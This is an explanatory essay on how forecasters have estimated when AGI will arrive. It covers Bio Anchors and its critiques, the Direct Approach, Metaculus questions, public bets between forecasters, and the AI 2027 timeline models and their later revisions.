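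*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap between benchmark-based estimates and performance in real work is growing. Naam used ECI scores to estimate the time horizons METR's method would give for recent models and compared them with success rates inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. For the leading model on September 1, the estimate was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure, which puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at about 12 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict.

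The comparison has two weaknesses. METR could not reliably measure a 26.7-hour horizon with its earlier tasks, so that number is itself an extrapolation from an index. The choice of an 80% success rate also makes a large difference. Some tasks that researchers give an agent may be impossible, for example because the idea behind an experiment is wrong, whereas few of METR's tasks are. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if one in four is impossible, it cannot reach 80%.

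The difference is much smaller at 50% reliability. OpenAI's 46% on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of roughly two to three hours, while Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours on METR's tasks in the spring. The gap is therefore at least a factor of five, but far below 133. The growth rate also looks different. If the logistic curve passes through both of OpenAI's October figures, 46% at about three hours and 80% at 12 minutes, and had the same slope in March, then the rise from 23% to 46% means that the 50% horizon grew about sixfold in seven months, at least as fast as METR's trend. This calculation is rough because the slope and the mix of tasks may have changed.

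The evidence doesn't show the gap closing. It may well be widening at the level of reliability most employers would want, even though agents are quickly becoming more likely to complete a given piece of real work at all. Both can happen if models keep gaining new abilities faster than they eliminate their occasional failures.

There is reason to expect the gap to last longest where success is hard to check, because reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in mathematics and programming, where checking is easy. METR's November update included tasks that depend more on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports no trend for these tasks. A forecaster would need one, because AI could not do nearly all of a scientist's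 job without taking over judgment-based work such as choosing what to research next.

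## How have forecasters dealt with their disagreement over these trends?

Nobody knows what loss, test score or time horizon a model would need to do nearly all intellectual work. Some forecasters have instead tried to estimate from the human brain how much compute AGI would need. Others have bet on specific milestones, added time for the skills that benchmarks leave out, or run a forecasting model and then rejected its result.

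### The brain as a reference point

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on transformative AI, usually called Bio Anchors, was the landmark forecast of the early 2020s. She wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder with a large interest in AI risk. Cotra used comparisons with biology, the "anchors", to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative system, and then estimated when a developer could afford that much. Extending a performance curve wouldn't have given her a date, because nobody knew what level of performance would be transformative.

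The most plausible anchors assume a model that does about as much computation per second as a human brain. The compute needed to train it depends on how long it must work on a task before getting feedback on whether it succeeded. For the same number of attempts, learning hour-long tasks takes 3,600 times as much compute as learning one-second tasks, and learning year-long tasks takes about 30 million times as much. Cotra made separate estimates for short, medium and long tasks. A much higher anchor was all the computation that animals' nervous systems had done during evolution, more than 90% of it in tiny worms called nematodes.

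According to Epoch AI, Cotra spread 90% of her probability across the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the whole method. He argued that the date of AGI depends on how much compute is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much compute AGI requires given that knowledge, and that only the first of these can be forecast from a graph. His main example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated the brain's computing power at 10 trillion operations per second and expected strong AI around 2010, when supercomputers would match it. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, so his hardware forecast was close, but strong AI did not arrive.

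Yudkowsky also argued that the brain is a poor guide to what a computer needs. A neuron can fire only about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do an enormous number of things in parallel, while a chip can do billions of steps a second, one after another. He thought Cotra's date was too late because, if existing methods weren't going to produce AGI until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

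### What went wrong with Bio Anchors?

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander concludes that most of Cotra's assumptions held up but her date is about twenty years too late. The main error was in the growth of effective compute, which is the compute used in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Cotra assumed it would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, as did Tom Davidson in his 2023 update of the model. In a 2025 comparison using Epoch AI's data, John Crox put the real figure at 10.7.

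Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how quickly chips would become cheaper. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but they improved about 200% a year. Her estimate came mainly from one paper on image recognition, which implied roughly 68% a year. She reduced this because researchers had been working directly on that task, whereas nobody could work directly on making transformative AI cheaper before it existed. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like that image recognition task. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

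Such an error matters because it compounds. Suppose AGI needs a trillion times the effective compute of 2020.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 times (as assumed) | 22 | 2042 |
| 8.3 times (only algorithms corrected) | 13 | 2033 |
| 10.7 times (as measured) | 12 | 2032 |

The real models are more complicated but behave similarly. Davidson's version, which also allowed for AI speeding up its own development, had a median of 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into it, the date moved to 2030.

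Alexander finds this encouraging because correcting one or two inputs would have produced a remarkably good forecast. But the only reason to call 2030 a good forecast is that many people now expect AGI around then. Events since 2020 have tested Cotra's assumptions about the growth of compute but have hardly tested her estimate of how much compute AGI needs, the part Yudkowsky objected to most. Astral Codex Ten rules out the lowest version of the brain anchor, because models can now do most tasks that take people seconds but are not yet AGI.

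Critics of the review replied that the methodological objection still applies. Averaging estimates helps when each is a noisy measurement of the same thing, but not when the estimates have no connection to it. Alexander points out that removing the highest and lowest anchors barely changes the result, because they roughly cancel out. One critic compared this to an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth, with a small chance of −100% because of the Second Coming and a small chance of 10,000,000% because of aliens. The extremes might cancel out, but a prime minister would be right to question the 2.5% figure too.

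They also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's better methods have arrived. Alexander thinks that having models use more computation when answering has changed the trend noticeably, but not enough to be the kind of breakthrough Yudkowsky had in mind. The critics note that GPT-5 probably used only a few times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. If so, a forecast based on training compute alone would have missed much of the recent progress. But using more computation to answer soon becomes more expensive than hiring a person, so it may not replace growth in training compute for long.

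Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was too late, but his argument didn't lead to a better one. Cotra's more avoidable mistake was overconfidence. Her model gave AGI less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as the current median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had pointed out that the model treated uncertain quantities such as algorithmic progress as fixed numbers. Giving each a range would have made an early date look more likely, even without knowing their true values.

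### Running a model without believing it

The Direct Approach based its estimate on loss instead of the brain, and a comparison shows that some forecasters had little trust in its answer. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on catastrophic risks. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, and 89 experts. Some of the questions happened to match inputs to the Direct Approach, so Rose Hadshar and the institute put the participants' answers into the model without changing its other assumptions.

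| | Epoch AI's inputs | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | 1.6–4.5 times | 1.2–1.6 times | 1.4–1.7 times |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Model's median date | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Participants' own probability by 2070 | – | 3.75% | 16% |

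The last row comes from a survey after the tournament. It defined transformative AI as anything that makes the world economy at least 15% larger in one year than in any previous year. At that rate, output doubles every five years. Even when given the superforecasters' cautious views on spending and algorithms, the model gave a probability 14 times as high as theirs.

The two forecasts may be consistent, because the model estimates when developers will have enough compute to train an AI that can do scientific work, while the survey asked about economic growth. Someone could accept the compute estimate and still expect regulation, war or equipment shortages to prevent growth of 15%. But the superforecasters would have to be very confident of this. If they gave AI a 53% chance of reaching the model's threshold by 2070, their 3.75% forecast implies at most a 7% chance of such growth given that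 AI reaches it. For the experts, the limit is about 25%.

The superforecasters could also reject the threshold, given the doubts about the judge's slowdown factor and about whether imitating papers amounts to doing science. Another possible reason is that the world economy has never grown by 15% in a year. That record is a sensible starting point, but it is weak evidence about a technology that might replace most human labour.

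Small probabilities like these are also imprecise. In the main tournament, the superforecasters' median for growth of over 15% by 2100 was 2.75%. In the later survey, they gave 3.75% for 2070. The figure for 2070 should be no higher than the one for 2100, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. They may have changed their minds, or they may have meant little more than "very unlikely" both times.

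Their inputs turned out to be far too low. The tournament closed in October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Some teams argued that the cost of the largest training runs had stayed at about $10 million for years and that technology companies were cutting spending. Epoch AI's estimate of spending growth was already much higher, and it later raised that estimate further. The estimate for algorithms is harder to judge, because the question was about image recognition. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

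This record is a good reason to discount superforecasters' views on how fast AI will improve. It is much weaker evidence against their economic forecasts, because Todd scored forecasts of AI progress, and the economic growth that the survey asked about hasn't happened.

Barnett also expected a later date than such models implied, but gave explicit reasons. In 2023, a compute-based model with assumptions close to Barnett's gave a date of about 2032 for transformative AI. Barnett added around four years because robots were still unimpressive, then allowed for possible delays from regulation and war, and for errors in the model. The resulting forecast had a median 20 to 30 years away and a 2% chance of transformative AI before 2030. A critic replied that the delays might not happen, and that a forecaster who doubts a model should assign more probability to extreme outcomes, including early ones.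 Barnett raised the 2% to 5% and later to 18%, partly because the forecasting website's sliders couldn't produce a curve that rose steeply enough after 2026.

### Can questions and bets settle the dispute?

A forecasting question replaces a vague term such as "AGI" with conditions that anyone can check. Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions, has asked several such questions. Its *When will a language model be developed* (2021) asked when a model would produce approximately human-level output when tested. The median prediction from 36 forecasters was June 2024. The question was still open in November 2025, even though GPT-4.5 had passed a Turing test that March.

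A more popular question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a single system to meet four conditions:

- It reliably passes a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner silver prize, an award for chatbots.
- It scores at least 90% on a robust test of working out what pronouns refer to.
- It does as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, using images of the pages and fewer than ten past exams in its training data.
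- It learns the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

In early 2020, the median Metaculus forecast for human-like AI was about 2051. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the median had since dropped by about 25 years, to January 2026. It then moved later, to April 2027 in a 2025 version of the page and to September 2027 in 2026, while AI was improving quickly.

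The most likely explanation is the video game. In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four conditions as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the pronoun test to GPT-3 and the exam to GPT-4, so the successes came from three different systems. Developers have little commercial reason to teach a general-purpose model an old Atari game. The date when all four conditions are met may therefore depend more on whether anyone tries to meet them than on how general AI has become.

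Bets add a financial reason to be honest, but they depend on the same kind of conditions. In 2022, a post on the forum LessWrong put the chance at over 30% that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, called this strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000. They listed seven milestones:

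1. A model scores above 80% on every one of the subjects in MMLU.
2. A developer trains a single model with more than 10³⁰ FLOP, or on hardware that would cost $1 billion to rent.
3. A model scores above 90% on MATH without a calculator.
4. A model solves more than 80% of the competition problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt.
5. An AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
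6. A robot loads and unloads a dishwasher reliably, without breaking anything, at close to human speed.
7. Tesla's self-driving cars make fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They offered even odds that no more than one of these would happen by the start of 2026. For the start of 2030, anyone betting against them had to risk three dollars to win one. One person took the first bet, with each side risking $500. Another took the second, risking $1,500 to win $500.

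The odds made the offer a poor test of the original claim. The second bet was worth taking only for someone who put the chance of two or more milestones by 2030 above 75%, so a person who agreed with the post's 30% could reasonably refuse. Some readers also pointed out that money is worth less to someone who expects a catastrophe before the bet pays out. (Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan had solved this problem in an earlier bet by having Caplan pay at the start.)

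The bet lasted less than two years. After Minerva's surprising score on MATH in June 2022, Barnett looked at the problems directly for the first time. Many were routine calculations, and the previous record had come from a version of GPT-2. The programming benchmark was also flawed, because incorrect programs could pass its tests. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, although neither had technically lost yet. Barnett said that almost every milestone had been badly chosen, and he still defended only the one about the dishwasher.

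The two sides still disagreed about what the result meant. One commenter argued that the bet had tested the claim about imminent danger and that Barnett should now expect AGI between 2025 and 2029. Barnett replied that this depended on the definition of AGI. If AGI meant scoring very highly on college exams, Barnett's median had moved from about 2030 to 2025. If it meant radically transforming the human condition, it had moved from about 2070 to 2047. Caplan's *AI Bet!* describes a later bet in which Barnett took the optimistic side on whether an AI could do well on Caplan's economics midterms.

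Passing an exam and transforming the economy are different events, so Barnett's position is consistent, but losing the bet could never have refuted the longer forecast. Barnett and Besiroglu had chosen benchmarks because people who expected AGI soon and people who expected it late could agree on how to score them. They could agree because the milestones did not include the disputed step from test scores to real work.

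### Adding time for what benchmarks leave out

The *Timelines Forecast* for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, tries to estimate that step. It predicts when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extends METR's time-horizon trend until it reaches a length that seems sufficient.

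The other method, benchmarks-and-gaps, starts with an estimate of when AI will reach the top of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then lists what an AI with that score would still lack, such as the ability to handle large codebases or work without automatic feedback, and adds time for each gap. This is a clear improvement on ending the forecast at a benchmark score, because anyone who disagrees can say which gap they think is underestimated.

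In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, the forecasting company FutureSearch used the same method and roughly agreed about when AI would master RE-Bench, but its median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder was January 2032. After considering factors outside the model, it chose November 2033. So nearly all of the disagreement was about what would happen after AI mastered the benchmark, where there was the least data.

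*Comments on AI 2027* raises a more general objection. People are bad at predicting which abilities a job requires, so once AI has crossed the gaps on the list, people tend to discover others. Chess is the standard example, since some people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play it well. The paper quotes a reply that, with older benchmarks, it was usually more obvious that solving them would fall far short of AGI. That may be true of RE-Bench, but it doesn't show that the list is complete, and if gaps are missing, the forecast will be too early.

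The time-horizon method had a different weakness. It gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first takes five months and each later one is 10% shorter. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

so the time horizon becomes infinite in a little over four years, whatever its starting value. A computational physicist who writes as titotal argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that such curves had no good conceptual justification and that the graphs were misleading. The forecasters accepted some of this. They agreed that a graph they had shared didn't represent the model's typical results, and dropped one of their arguments for accelerating growth. They still considered theirs the least bad model available. Titotal thought a model needs strong theory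 or a good fit to past data before anyone makes decisions based on it.

The scenario did make many checkable predictions. In early 2026, its authors graded those for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, they put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gives 75% rather than 65%, but nearly half of those predictions were about compute, which the authors considered less important than abilities.

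### Why did the AI 2027 authors keep changing their dates?

Their timelines became longer during 2025 and shorter in 2026. They also switched to a slightly different milestone, the "automated coder", which an AI company has when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's time horizons were growing faster. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his estimate of four months per doubling, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

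By August, they had more serious doubts about time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it was unclear which time horizon corresponded to an automated coder, or whether any finite one did. They preferred a measure called coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so they assumed that the amount above 1 grows exponentially. The time to an automated coder is then

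T = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

where u is the uplift today, U is the uplift at which AI could replace the engineers and d is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's estimates were 2, 20 and five months. This gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which is May 2028.

The threshold is less arbitrary than a time horizon, but today's uplift is hard to measure. METR's trial found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, probably an underestimate, while the typical answer in a survey of Anthropic employees was 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, a starting uplift of 1.2 gives a date of May 2029, and 4 gives autumn 2027.

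They also tried a forecast based on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be. Their overall medians for the automated coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, who thought there was a 10% chance it would come after 2070. They now judged that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*.

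The largest revision came in November, after METR's report of faster progress at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's own contribution had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given this less than a 4% chance. When they kept only the simulated futures in which it had happened, the median date for an AI that a company would prefer to the world's best human research team was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

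They were right to take the surprise seriously, but the filtered forecast deserves caution. When a model gives an event less than a 4% chance and the event happens, the simulated futures that pass the filter may match it for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion. Anthropic's redactions also make it hard for outsiders to check METR's estimate.

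### What do forecasters expect now?

Forecasters still disagree by decades. Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote the 2023 dialogue between a believer and a sceptic, announced that he had changed his mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026). Two weeks later, Ege Erdil gave a more cautious forecast in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate on Patel's podcast. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports an even later date from LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

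| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI preferable to the best human team of AI researchers | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Metaculus | General AI, under the site's own conditions | Median November 2030 |
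| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| LEAP | AI better than top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | Median 2050 |

Some of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. An AI that does excellent research at ten times the cost of a person would not meet LEAP's definition, and full automation may take much longer than matching experts. Lee points out that the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it, so nobody will be able to grade the prediction properly. The date of the forecast also matters. LEAP's members answered in April and May 2026, before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's report on Anthropic.

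The forecasters also doubt different steps between compute and AGI. Lifland and his co-authors worry least about whether AI can do real work in AI research, because they now estimate its effect there directly. They are much less certain about the step from AI research to other white-collar jobs, as the range of 35% to 65% shows.

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because it advanced so quickly in mathematics. But progress on test-like problems may not carry over to real work. AI research resembles mathematics in that researchers can often measure whether a change improved a model. However, experiments take time and compute, and in METR's November tests, models did poorly on the tasks that depended on judgment.

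Erdil is more doubtful about the last step. In the debate, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself rapidly enough to surpass every human expert before 2029, but thinks automating everything will probably take more than another decade. That estimate is still earlier than the date of 2045 or later that Erdil and Besiroglu gave in 2025, though the definitions may differ.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote AI as Normal Technology, doubt a much earlier step in the chain, from loss to new abilities. In a 2024 essay, they saw "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI". They describe progress as a ladder on which each rung, such as training models to follow instructions, makes computers more general, and they say nobody knows how many rungs remain. They also accused forecasters of confusing benchmark scores with usefulness.

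Reinforcement learning and long reasoning have since supplied much of the progress, so their claim about scaling alone remains untested. They also leaned towards the view that language models can do little beyond the tasks in their training data, which looks much weaker after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Their best argument is that a trend doesn't show when it will level off. Processor clock speeds and airliner speeds both rose for decades and then levelled off, partly because going faster was no longer worthwhile, and a forecaster can't rule out the same for AI by fitting the curve more carefully. But the argument doesn't favour a late date over an early one, since nothing in the trend before 2024 showed that progress was about to speed up either.
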